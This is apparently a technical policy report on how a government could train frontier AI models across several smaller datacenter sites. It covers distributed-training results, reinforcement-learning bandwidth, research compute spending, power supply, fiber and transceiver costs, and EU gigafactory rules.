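Chips from different makers are harder to combine in synchronous training because they use different communication software. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) first sent the data through the CPUs' memory and then developed a faster direct route. With DiLoCo, each site can use its own software within the site and only has to exchange parameters in an agreed format. Luo and colleagues warn that mixing number formats can cause unnoticed errors.

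### Why test results differ

In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported one of the most encouraging results. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two different clusters 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, connected by a link of 25 gigabits per second. The model's loss, measured in bits per byte, was about 1 percent lower (better) than that of a model trained the standard way. Sending 16-bit changes for all the parameters once would take about 20 seconds over this link, while a signal takes less than a tenth of a second to travel between the clusters.

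A 1 percent improvement doesn't mean that splitting a run makes training better. If Core Automation used an outer momentum step, that step alone could account for part of the gain, as it did for Charles and colleagues' single copy. Tuning can also produce differences of this size. In Reddy's simulation, the language model did 0.9 to 1.3 percent better with 1-bit updates than with exact ones because the compression made each update smaller. When Reddy shrank the exact updates by the same amount, the improvement was just as large.

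Palanciyan and colleagues got a much worse result in October 2026. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 20,000 steps on Snellius, LUMI and the American supercomputer Frontier, which are up to 7,400 kilometers apart. The three-site run reached a perplexity (another form of loss, where lower is better) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training on one machine. An earlier two-site run reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, compared with less than six on the single machine.

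The loss at a perplexity of 34.7 is about 6 percent higher than at 28.2. For a model of similar size, Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.2 percent with two copies and 0.7 percent with four.

Tuning probably explains much of this. Palanciyan and colleagues used standard DiLoCo settings and kept the tokens, steps and combined batch size the same as in the centralized run. Raising the centralized run's learning rate alone lowered its perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, so the baseline was also far from its best. Charles and colleagues looked for the best settings for each method. An earlier project, Photon, reported that split training beat centralized training, but its split version took about eight times as many steps for the same number of tokens.

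The longer rounds, with H = 100 instead of 30, and the short run may also have hurt the results. The centralized baseline's speed and duration imply a run of only about 3.9 billion tokens, or 200 rounds. The three-site result also isn't a clean test of three sites, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway and Snellius finished alone.

The practical results are more useful to a government with shared supercomputers. Each exchange and checkpoint took about 110 seconds, however long the round was. This took up 32 percent of the time at H = 100, 5.7 percent at H = 1,000 and 3.1 percent at H = 2,000. The model is only 1.3 gigabytes, so a dedicated line and better software should make the exchange far faster. The team also wrote a program that assigns blocks of training text to each site and reclaims them if the site drops out. Sites left the run four times, and no block was lost or used twice.

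Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious concern in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained nanochat, a small open-source chatbot with about 550 million parameters, using eight copies and H = 100. After pretraining, the DiLoCo version scored 0.179 on a set of basic language tests, compared with 0.207 for the standard version. The gap grew when they trained both versions on conversations. The standard version then scored 33 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while the DiLoCo version scored 25 percent, the same as guessing. Switching the DiLoCo version to standard training after pretraining didn't help.

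Acker and colleagues suspect that the copies developed incompatible internal representations, which averaging then blurred, but they didn't test this directly. A simpler explanation may be that the DiLoCo version was too weak after pretraining to learn the later tasks. Its loss at that point was 0.15 to 0.20 higher, three to four times the gap that Charles and colleagues found for the same model size and number of copies. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no harm to later training stages when pretraining had gone well. Still, the nanochat result is a good reason to compare models after full training, and not only by pretraining loss.

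| Test | Model | Setup | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion, dense | 2 copies, H = 30 | loss 0.1% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion, dense | 8 copies, H = 30 | loss 1.1% higher |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion, dense | 8 groups, H = 24 | text score 69.8 instead of 70.1 |
| Core Automation | about 32 billion, mixture-of-experts | 2 clusters, 25 Gb/s | bits per byte about 1% lower |
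| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion, dense | 3 supercomputers, H = 100 | perplexity 34.7 instead of 28.2 |
| Acker and colleagues | 0.55 billion, dense | 8 copies, H = 100 | basic score 0.179 instead of 0.207 |

The good results came with larger models, shorter rounds or careful tuning, and most were from companies with long experience of training large models. A national project with three sites can train a few copies of a large model, and both the small number of copies and the model's size help, but it would have to do the tuning itself.

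### Training over the public internet

Some groups have gone much further and trained models on computers that volunteers and small companies connect over ordinary internet lines. The most thoroughly documented example is Agora, a system from the company Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributors supplied the computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

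A consumer card can't hold the whole model, so Agora divides it into seven pipeline stages and gives each computer one. The intermediate results passed between stages would normally be far too much data to send, so Agora represents them with far fewer numbers, which cuts the traffic by a factor of about 100. Computers with the same stage train separately and occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. Other programs send each portion of text along the fastest available route and avoid computers that have failed.

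Contributors' computers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Agora still processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized H100 cluster, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. In smaller tests, training worked well even when some computers were ten times as fast as others. Results worsened only when fewer than about 85 percent of the computers took part in the averaging.

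However, the run used little compute. By the usual rule, it took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which the three sites in the example could do in about 16 minutes.

Other internet runs have been somewhat larger. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as Grok 4. In one of them, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens in 2024. It used DiLoCo with H = 100 and sent the changes as 8-bit numbers. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, which suggests that DiLoCo wasted little compute.

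Epoch AI thinks that better compression and streaming could allow much larger training runs over the internet, and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. The compute used in the largest of these runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips for that this decade. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the training speed of a frontier datacenter.

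Governments can put 10,000 identical chips at a site and rent a line hundreds of times faster than a home connection, and they don't have to worry about strangers joining the run. If Agora can keep 63 percent of its efficiency under much worse conditions, three government sites should do considerably better. They still need to know whether model quality holds up at a much larger scale.

### No published test at frontier scale

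Nobody has published a test of infrequent synchronization on a frontier training run. EUROPA's model has about 30 times as many parameters as Core Automation's. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much as the largest internet run Epoch AI listed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 150 times as much as that internet run. The trend toward smaller losses in larger models is encouraging, but a government would have to rely on it far beyond the measured range.

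A government can test much of this at a single site before it pays for fiber, because drift depends on the number of copies, the length of the rounds and the training settings, not on the distance between the chips. It can divide the site's 10,000 GB200s into three groups, synchronize them every 30 or 100 steps, and compare the result with ordinary training. Repeating Charles and colleagues' largest run would take less than half an hour at 35 percent utilization. Training EUROPA's model on a tenth of the planned tokens would take about 21 hours for each method. Such tests could miss problems that appear late in training. Reddy's small network needed much more precise updates at that stage than the language model did early on.

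## Reinforcement learning, experiments and other work that needs little bandwidth between sites

A 400-gigabit line is 50 to 75 times too slow for the three example sites to pretrain a model together at full speed, but it is fast enough for most of an AI developer's other computing. In reinforcement learning, the sites mainly exchange new parameters and text. Small experiments can run entirely at one site.

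At the leading companies, this other computing also takes far more chip time than a typical final training run. At $2 per H100-hour, the money Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 would have paid for more than 25 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How reinforcement learning divides the work

The reinforcement learning loop has three parts that can run on separate chips. Generators run copies of the model to attempt tasks. A grader scores each attempt, for example by testing the code the model wrote. The trainer uses the scores to update the model and sends the new parameters, also called weights, back to the generators.

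In GRPO, a common version that Epoch AI describes, the generators attempt each task several times, and the trainer compares those attempts with one another. The usual formula is:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

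In the three-site example, one site could train while the other two generate. The 8-bit weights of EUROPA's 952-billion-parameter model total 7.6 terabits, which take 19 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit line. Each generating site needs only one copy per update, because its internal network can pass the weights to every rack.

The attempts are much smaller. A batch of 4,096 attempts averaging 32,000 tokens has 131 million tokens. Eight bytes per token is enough for the token and the probability the model gave it, so the whole batch is about 1 gigabyte and takes 0.02 seconds to send. If the trainer also needs a record of which experts processed each token, that record adds about 1.2 kilobytes per token for EUROPA's model, and the batch takes about 3 seconds to send.

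A generator needs fast connections only among the chips that hold its copy of the model. An 8-bit copy of EUROPA's model takes 0.95 TB, which fits easily in a GB200 rack, so each rack can work independently. On JUPITER, one copy would fill at least ten chips, so it would need three of the machine's four-chip groups.

### How far the generators can fall behind

In the simplest version of the loop, the generators stop after each batch and wait for the new weights. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with the old weights until the new ones arrive. Epoch AI reports that generators often use weights that are 2 to 5 updates old.

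Old attempts are less useful because the current model might no longer make them. The trainer can correct for this by comparing the probability of each token under the current model with its probability under the version that generated it. If the older version gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, the trainer counts that token half as much. The correction takes another forward pass with the current weights and works poorly once the two versions differ a lot.

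The range of 2 to 5 updates is common practice rather than a measured limit, and a trillion-parameter model might tolerate more or less. A team can find its own limit at a single site by delaying the new weights by two, five or ten updates and comparing the results.

The lag depends on how long the weights take to arrive, how long an attempt takes and how often the trainer updates the model:

lag in updates ≈ (transfer time + attempt time) / time between updates

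An attempt that starts just before new weights arrive can be one more update behind. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 32,000 tokens takes 320 seconds. To keep the lag within five updates, the trainer must then leave about 85 seconds between updates with a 400 Gb/s link, about 99 seconds with a 100 Gb/s link, and 80 seconds even with unlimited bandwidth. Bandwidth therefore matters much less than the length of the attempts, and a signal delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter.

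Long attempts also limit how many chips one run can use. At 35 percent utilization, about 350 GB200s could process this batch of 131 million tokens in 85 seconds. If the generators used four times as much computing power as the trainer, the whole run would use about 1,750 chips. Using all 30,000 chips would require batches about 17 times as large, or many runs at the same time.

DeepSeek-AI trains specialist models first, and then trains a single model to imitate them. This method suits separate sites well because a government could train a different specialist at each site, and the sites would not need to exchange anything until the specialists were finished.

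### INTELLECT-2 and its successors

Prime Intellect tested reinforcement learning over the public internet with INTELLECT-2. In December 2025, Epoch AI described it as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far. More than 800 nodes took part, and the run started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

The generators used four times as much computing power as the training nodes. One reason is that generation takes more chip time than the backward pass of training, even though its forward pass takes half as many operations. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch parameters from memory and then do only a little arithmetic with them.

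Prime Intellect also discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score. If half the groups are discarded, the generators have to produce twice as many attempts for the same amount of training, so an even larger share of the work is done on chips that don't need a fast network.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered generators can work, but its model was dense and had only a thirtieth as many parameters as EUROPA's. A 16-bit copy of its 32-billion-parameter model takes less than nine minutes to download over a one-gigabit line, while a copy of EUROPA's would take over four hours. A trillion-parameter run therefore needs faster links, like those a government could rent between its sites.

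Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, with asynchronous reinforcement learning on a larger scale, but in a centralized setting. Epoch AI thinks the model's success will lead to larger decentralized runs. That seems plausible, since the same training loop would work over a longer network link, but the company did not test this with INTELLECT-3.

### Synthetic data and the share of a run that sites can divide

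Synthetic data is training text that a model writes. Generating it is even easier to spread across sites than reinforcement learning, because the generators can use the same weights for weeks. In its SYNTHETIC-2 project, Prime Intellect generated such data on scattered computers. The project used pipeline parallelism, so no computer had to hold the whole model.

A small site with a few racks could spend months generating text and then deliver it in minutes. At four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek-V4's whole training set, would take 44 minutes to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second line.

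Companies have disclosed little about how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that limit covers pretraining and everything after it combined. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that AI progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending. This implies that reinforcement learning's share was still fairly small when the post appeared, but that is one forum author's view.

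The share matters a great deal for the three sites. Suppose only one of them does the pretraining and all three divide the rest evenly. If pretraining takes a share p of the total chip time, the speed relative to a single site is:

speed = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / 3)

If pretraining takes 90 percent of the chip time, the three sites finish only 1.07 times as fast as one. At 50 percent they are 1.5 times as fast, and at 20 percent 2.1 times. During pretraining, the other two sites can generate data with an earlier model or run experiments.

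### Where the rest of the computing goes

A developer also uses chips for experiments, failed runs, evaluations and serving users. Dean and Larsen's proposed categories for compute disclosures also include chips that run safety filters and chips that sit idle, such as spares and newly installed racks. They group evaluations, a company's own coding agents and the generators in reinforcement learning as internal inference. All three run a finished copy of the model, so they can usually share the same small sites.

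Epoch AI compared research and serving costs at three companies. Its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports about 2025, and it calls them somewhat speculative. Its figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two companies published before going public.

Anthropic has since published its own accounts. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this money went to research and development, and gives an estimate of less than a third for serving customers.

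The last column of the table converts research spending into a number of H100s running continuously, assuming each costs $2 an hour. The companies' actual prices differ, so these numbers give only a rough sense of scale.

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Serving | H100s running nonstop for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 234,000 |
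| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | under $3 billion | over 500,000 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 11,000 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 21,000 |

These figures for research spending include final runs but don't list them separately. At the same price, though, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost less than 4 percent of Anthropic's research spending in those six months. Final runs could take a larger share in future. If Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's next model is right, that run would cost about $2.4 billion.

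Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, from July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute and research driven by AI took about 12 percent. Neither number measures how much went to final runs or reinforcement learning.

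The available figures for OpenAI combine research, training and serving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

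### Does research compute drive progress?

Developers run experiments partly to avoid wasting a large run. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with Anthropic's scaling lead, describes useful results going to the people who plan the big training runs, so they are less uncertain when they commit compute. A developer with few chips can test fewer ideas, so it has to guess more often.

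The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a dispute about Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic employees and analyzed internal data that the company provided between mid-August and late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models' ability to do "well specified tasks" was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

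Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labor, whether human or AI, makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the compute makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. When Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent.

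Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit the resulting progress to either the chips or the AI help. A government would need both to match Anthropic's pace, so it doesn't need to settle that question.

Other estimates also treat compute as a limit on what faster researchers can achieve. In July, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. Greenblatt's formula gives the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labor, and better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments.

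These are informed guesses, and they may share assumptions. None of them comes from a test in which a company changed only its research compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. The exponents shouldn't be read as measurements, but it is hard to dispute that research progress depends on compute, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work.

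### What small sites can do and what they can't

Most experiments fit at a small site. Training the largest model in Charles and colleagues' experiments, which had 10 billion parameters, took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. One rack of 72 GB200s could do that in a little over two days at 35 percent utilization, and a site of 10,000 chips has almost 140 racks. Three such sites could run more than 400 of these experiments at once, and the teams would only need to share code, data and results.

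Some experiments have to be much larger, because a method that helps at 10²⁵ FLOP may do little in a small test. A 10²⁵ FLOP test would occupy a whole site for 13 days but still wouldn't need a link to another site. Moving a paused training run between sites is also practical, since the full training state of EUROPA's model is about 15 TB and takes five minutes to send.

| Work | What crosses the link | Time at 400 Gb/s | How often |
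|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous pretraining at three sites | two-thirds of the gradient | 25 s | every 0.5 s at full speed |
| Reinforcement learning | 8-bit weights | 19 s | every 85 s in the example |
| Reinforcement learning | 131 million tokens of attempts | 0.02 s | every 85 s in the example |
| Synthetic data | 33 trillion tokens | 44 min | once |
| Experiment with a 10-billion-parameter model | 200 billion tokens of training text | 16 s | once |
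| Moving a paused run | full training state | 5 min | rarely |

Serving users is also easy to divide, since each rack can answer requests with its own copy of the model and send only the results.

The total amount of computing is a much harder problem for a government. The logged pretraining runs of Apertus 1.5 used only about 2 million of its 9 million chip-hours. If a national project divided its time the same way, a final run that takes one site 132 days and the other work would together take that site about 590 days. Three sites could do it all in about 200 days, close to the seven-month limit after which a run's methods are too old. The sites wouldn't need to pretrain together, because one could do the final run while the others did the rest.

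That would be enough for one model, but the leading companies do far more research between models. Three sites have about 76,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of what Anthropic's research spending would have paid for in the first half of 2026. Greenblatt's formula implies that the three sites would make progress at about 42 percent of Anthropic's pace if they had as many equally good researchers, and at 12 percent with a tenth of the labor. The formula may not hold for such large differences, and it leaves out that a government can copy published methods.

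The gap is also growing. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. You estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

A national project could more realistically model itself on MiniMax or Z.ai. One site of 10,000 GB200s has slightly more computing power than Z.ai's research spending would have bought in early 2025, and more than twice as much as MiniMax's would have. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) counts such companies as "compute-poor". Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI lists difficulty running experiments among the handicaps of compute-poor companies.

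## When several smaller sites can replace one large one

A government with 30,000 GB200s should put them all at one site if it can get about 82 megawatts there. Splitting them among smaller sites makes sense if those sites already exist, if several countries are paying, or if the smaller sites could open much sooner. The fiber for a synchronous run across them would cost a few percent as much as the datacenters and chips. But today's research networks have far too little capacity for such a run, so the government would need its own fiber.

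### Power

Epoch AI argues that a grid can supply many medium-sized sites more easily than one multi-gigawatt site, partly because utilities build for the hours of highest demand. This leaves many power plants with spare capacity, but only a few hundred megawatts each. The most Epoch AI found at one location in the eastern US was about 800 megawatts, at a Maryland gas plant that produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that American datacenters could use 76 gigawatts of existing spare capacity if they reduced their consumption for 22 hours a year.

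Utilities also take a financial risk when they build for one huge customer. If that customer goes bankrupt, new users are harder to find for one large connection than for several smaller ones in different regions. In the US, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Very large loads can also destabilize a grid, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

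Cignal AI's *800G coherent pluggable shipments to exceed $1B revenue in 2026* (2025) also attributes the growing demand for links between AI sites to limits on power and space. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes companies spreading clusters of more than 100,000 chips over several datacenters. But Colossus 2 already has 1,246 megawatts at one site, so the power limit for a single site is probably well above one gigawatt.

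National projects need far less power than that level. Epoch AI allows 196 kilowatts for each GB200 rack, including cooling. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 27 megawatts and 30,000 need 82. The smallest of the 23 power plants in Epoch AI's plan could supply all three example sites more than three times over. A large EU gigafactory built to full size might need about 200 megawatts with cooling, roughly the level at which the long American waiting times begin.

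A shortage of power is therefore a weak reason to split 30,000 chips across sites, but a long wait for power could be a good one. At 35 percent utilization, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 30,000 chips 68 days. Infrequent synchronization across three sites wastes about a fifth of the compute, which would add 17 days. If the small sites could open more than 17 days before the large one, they would finish the first run sooner, though the large site would be faster for every later run.

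### What the link costs

Epoch AI estimates that its network of 23 sites, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber and 6 petabits per second on each link, would cost $410 million. About $290 million would go to fiber and digging, and $120 million to switches. Building the datacenters would cost about $90 billion, so the network adds less than 1 percent to the cost.

That estimate leaves out the long-distance transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. Cignal AI forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 200,000 of them in 2026 for more than $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the transceivers cost $1.7 billion and the whole network $2.1 billion, which is 2.4 percent of construction costs. The network's share stays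 below 1 percent only if the total also includes the $150 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the chip racks.

The price is uncertain because both of Cignal AI's figures are minimums. At $10,000 per module, the network would cost $3.9 billion, or 4.3 percent of the construction cost.

Epoch AI also leaves out the amplifiers that strengthen the light along the route, which it expects to add at most $4.8 million. That estimate is based on $1,000 per kilometer, but the route has 120 pairs of fibers, and each pair needs its own amplifiers. If the $1,000 covers only one pair, the amplifiers could cost up to $580 million.

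Supply could be a bigger problem than price. The plan needs 1.7 times as many modules as Cignal AI expected the whole industry to ship in 2026, and Lightwave's *Keeping up with production* describes manufacturers trying to keep up with a surge in orders. However, if the chips keep computing while they exchange gradients, 340 terabits per second is enough, and the network needs only about 20,000 modules, which cost $100 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that the network is a small part of the cost therefore still holds after the correction.

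The costs are distributed very differently in the three-site example, which has three routes of 500 kilometers and needs 32 Tb/s on each.

| Item | Epoch AI's 23 sites | Three example sites |
|---|---|---|
| Digging | $256 million | $80 million |
| Fiber and casing | $33 million | about $5 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $0.1 million |
| Transceivers at $5,000 each | $1.7 billion | $1.2 million |
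| Total without amplifiers | $2.1 billion | about $86 million |
| Share of construction and racks | 0.9% | 4% |

Digging makes up nearly all of the smaller network's cost, and a trench costs about the same whether it holds one pair of fibers or a hundred. The transceivers cost little in total because each route needs only 80. Their range is also sufficient. Bell Labs' *Infinite Capacity Engine* lists more than 1,700 kilometers for one 800-gigabit model.

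The government could save about $27 million by leaving out one of the three routes and connecting the sites in a line. Each remaining link would then have to carry a full gradient in each direction instead of two-thirds of one. That raises the capacity each link needs from 32 to 48 Tb/s, or 60 channels, which still fit on one pair of fibers. But a single cable break would cut off at least one site.

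### What research networks carry today

Research networks already connect most public supercomputers, but they are at least 20 times too slow for synchronous training. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's network, has a total capacity of 85 Tb/s over 15,000 miles (24,000 kilometers) of fiber (ESnet, 2026). The three example links would need 60 to 90 Tb/s, about as much as the entire network's capacity. When the current generation of ESnet opened, its single links carried between 400 Gb/s and 1 Tb/s, according to Converge Digest's *ESnet6 brings 46 Tbps capacity* (2022).

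Internet2, which connects American universities, uses 400 Gb/s circuits. *Four Updates Shaping the Internet2 Network Infrastructure This Fall* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the circuits from Kansas City through Chicago to Ashburn are already about half full. Internet2 plans to complete an 800 Gb/s backbone in 2028.

Europe's shared backbone, GÉANT, connects more than 40 national research networks. Its operator announced that in January it finished installing equipment that supports 800 Gb/s connections (GÉANT, 2026). Three national networks share a new 400 Gb/s link between Montreal and Amsterdam, according to CANARIE (2026), the Canadian partner.

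These networks can have enough capacity for normal science traffic and still be unsuitable for training. On February 13, CESNET (2026), the Czech research network, measured an average of 19 Gb/s arriving from GÉANT, with a peak of 239 Gb/s. A training run with infrequent synchronization over a 400 Gb/s line could continuously send more than 20 times that average. This would affect other users, so even this method needs a reserved line.

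The EU is buying something close to that. GÉANT's *EuroHPC HyperConnectivity* describes a four-year contract worth up to €60 million to connect Europe's public supercomputers and AI factories at terabits per second. The first services were due to start in 2026, and national research networks will run them in the Nordic countries, according to LUMI. If two sites could reserve 1 Tb/s of this capacity, they could train together by synchronizing about once every 25 steps. Full-speed synchronous training would need 20 to 30 times as much bandwidth.

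Growth is unlikely to close that gap soon. In *AI (Artificial Intelligence), AmSC (American Science Cloud), and the Genesis Mission*, Guok (2026) expects AI to lead ESnet's next generation to add 50 to 70 percent more capacity than past growth would imply. Guok, ESnet's chief technology officer, acknowledges that research networks may not match the scale of the largest cloud companies.

### Who would own and light the fiber

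To get the capacity, a government can lay its own fiber, lease unused ("dark") fiber and "light" it by attaching its own equipment, or pay an operator for a finished service.

EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition of Hyperconnectivity Services for HPC Systems* (2024) specifies HyperConnectivity as "Network-as-a-Service", so GÉANT and its partners supply and maintain the connection. This suits a team that needs 400 Gb/s or 1 Tb/s and has no network engineers to spare.

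At 32 Tb/s, leasing fiber is probably better. One pair per route is enough, and lighting it requires about $400,000 of transceivers, plus amplifiers. WhiteFiber has shown that a fairly small company can do this. Research networks also make such deals. GÉANT, for example, bought a long-term right to use part of a transatlantic cable from EXA Infrastructure. A national research network could therefore lease and light the fiber on the government's behalf.

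Each section of a fiber route between two countries may have a different owner, so the contract should make one operator responsible for the whole route. That operator should monitor the line from end to end and pay if too many packets are lost.

### Several countries, operators and timetables

One bid for an EU gigafactory shows what a multi-country project might look like. Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to run four sites as a single facility, in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia, and Sweden. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia will supply the network between them. Oulu is roughly 620 kilometers from Iru in a straight line, and Iru is about 220 kilometers from Valmiera, similar to the distances in the three-site example.

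EU rules allow multi-site projects but favor large sites. EuroHPC JU requires a single management and business model, and allows only one site per country in a cross-border project. At least one site must grow to 75,000 H100-equivalents. When EuroHPC JU scores a bid's size, it counts only the sites that reach full scale. In its example of a project with sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips, the smallest site adds nothing to the score.

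The rules for public computing time make joint training harder still. If a project has several sites in one country, the EU buys time only at the largest, so a public team couldn't use that time to train across all of them. In a cross-border project, the EU buys time at one site in each country and divides its money in proportion to the sites' size. If one site has 40,000 chips and the other 10,000, the first gets four-fifths of the money. A team could combine its time at both, but only if both sites made enough chips available at once.

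National timetables rarely match. EuroHPC JU has already extended one bidding deadline because governments needed longer to approve their budgets. If the third site in the example opens more than 34 days late, the first two should start without it, because a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 102 days on two sites and 68 on three. The third can join later if the software allows sites to be added mid-run.

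Separate operators also schedule their own repairs. If each site is available 95 percent of the time and outages are unrelated, all three are available together only 86 percent of the time. Software that can keep training when a site is down would keep an average of 95 percent of the chips working. The operators should schedule maintenance on the same days, because closing all three sites at once loses less joint training time than closing them on different days.

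The links can also fail. If one of the three example routes breaks, the other two can still connect all the sites, but each must carry the full gradient. At 32 Tb/s, the transfer takes 0.48 seconds instead of 0.32, and training continues at about three-quarters of its normal speed. A government could avoid most of this loss by installing 48 Tb/s on each route from the start, which would require only 120 more transceivers, at a cost of about $600,000.

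### Why companies still build large campuses

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power. One campus means fewer permits, simpler software and no long cables to break. It is also a safer choice if training methods change, because a large cluster can run any method that works across several sites, while a group of sites can't run methods that need heavy communication. Crusoe, a datacenter developer, designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts.

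Epoch AI predicts that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and split their clusters once they need more than 10 gigawatts. Microsoft is already linking its Fairwater sites with dedicated networks before reaching that threshold, and Meta is doing the same for the regions of Prometheus. Cignal AI expects cloud companies to buy more than 80 percent of the equipment that plugs long-distance optics directly into routers and switches, with Meta as the first customer for the newest modules.

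These companies still use large sites, and they link them to get more capacity than one campus can offer. A government with three 10,000-chip sites would link them to match a single campus that many companies already have. The companies' choice shows that links are affordable and useful, but it is weak evidence that small sites are a good starting point.

One advantage of a network is that a government can build it in stages. It can open one site, use it for complete training runs, and add a second when money or power becomes available. But if the first site has room and power for more chips, expanding it is simpler.

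### The dispute over Europe's gigafactories

Sieker argues that the EU puts too much weight on computing power and too little on who will use it. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and five companies had trained 25 of them. Only two of the 36 were European, both from the French company Mistral. Only companies that train models at this scale need a whole gigafactory, and Mistral already has its own datacenter partner. Sieker therefore recommends serving many smaller customers, offering them training and support as well as chips, and asking bidders for evidence of demand.

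Sieker also lists talent and data among Europe's problems. In 2022, 57 percent of the world's top AI researchers worked in the US, compared with 16 percent in Britain, France and Germany combined.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, says instead that Europe has strong talent, with 30 percent more AI researchers per person than the US, but that a lack of computing power has held them back, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU readies $30 billion investment in gigawatt AI data centers*. Both claims about talent could be true, because one counts all researchers and the other only the most successful. When the tender opened, Virkkunen called access to computing on this scale a strategic necessity, as Verdict's *EU fund seven AI gigafactories* reports.

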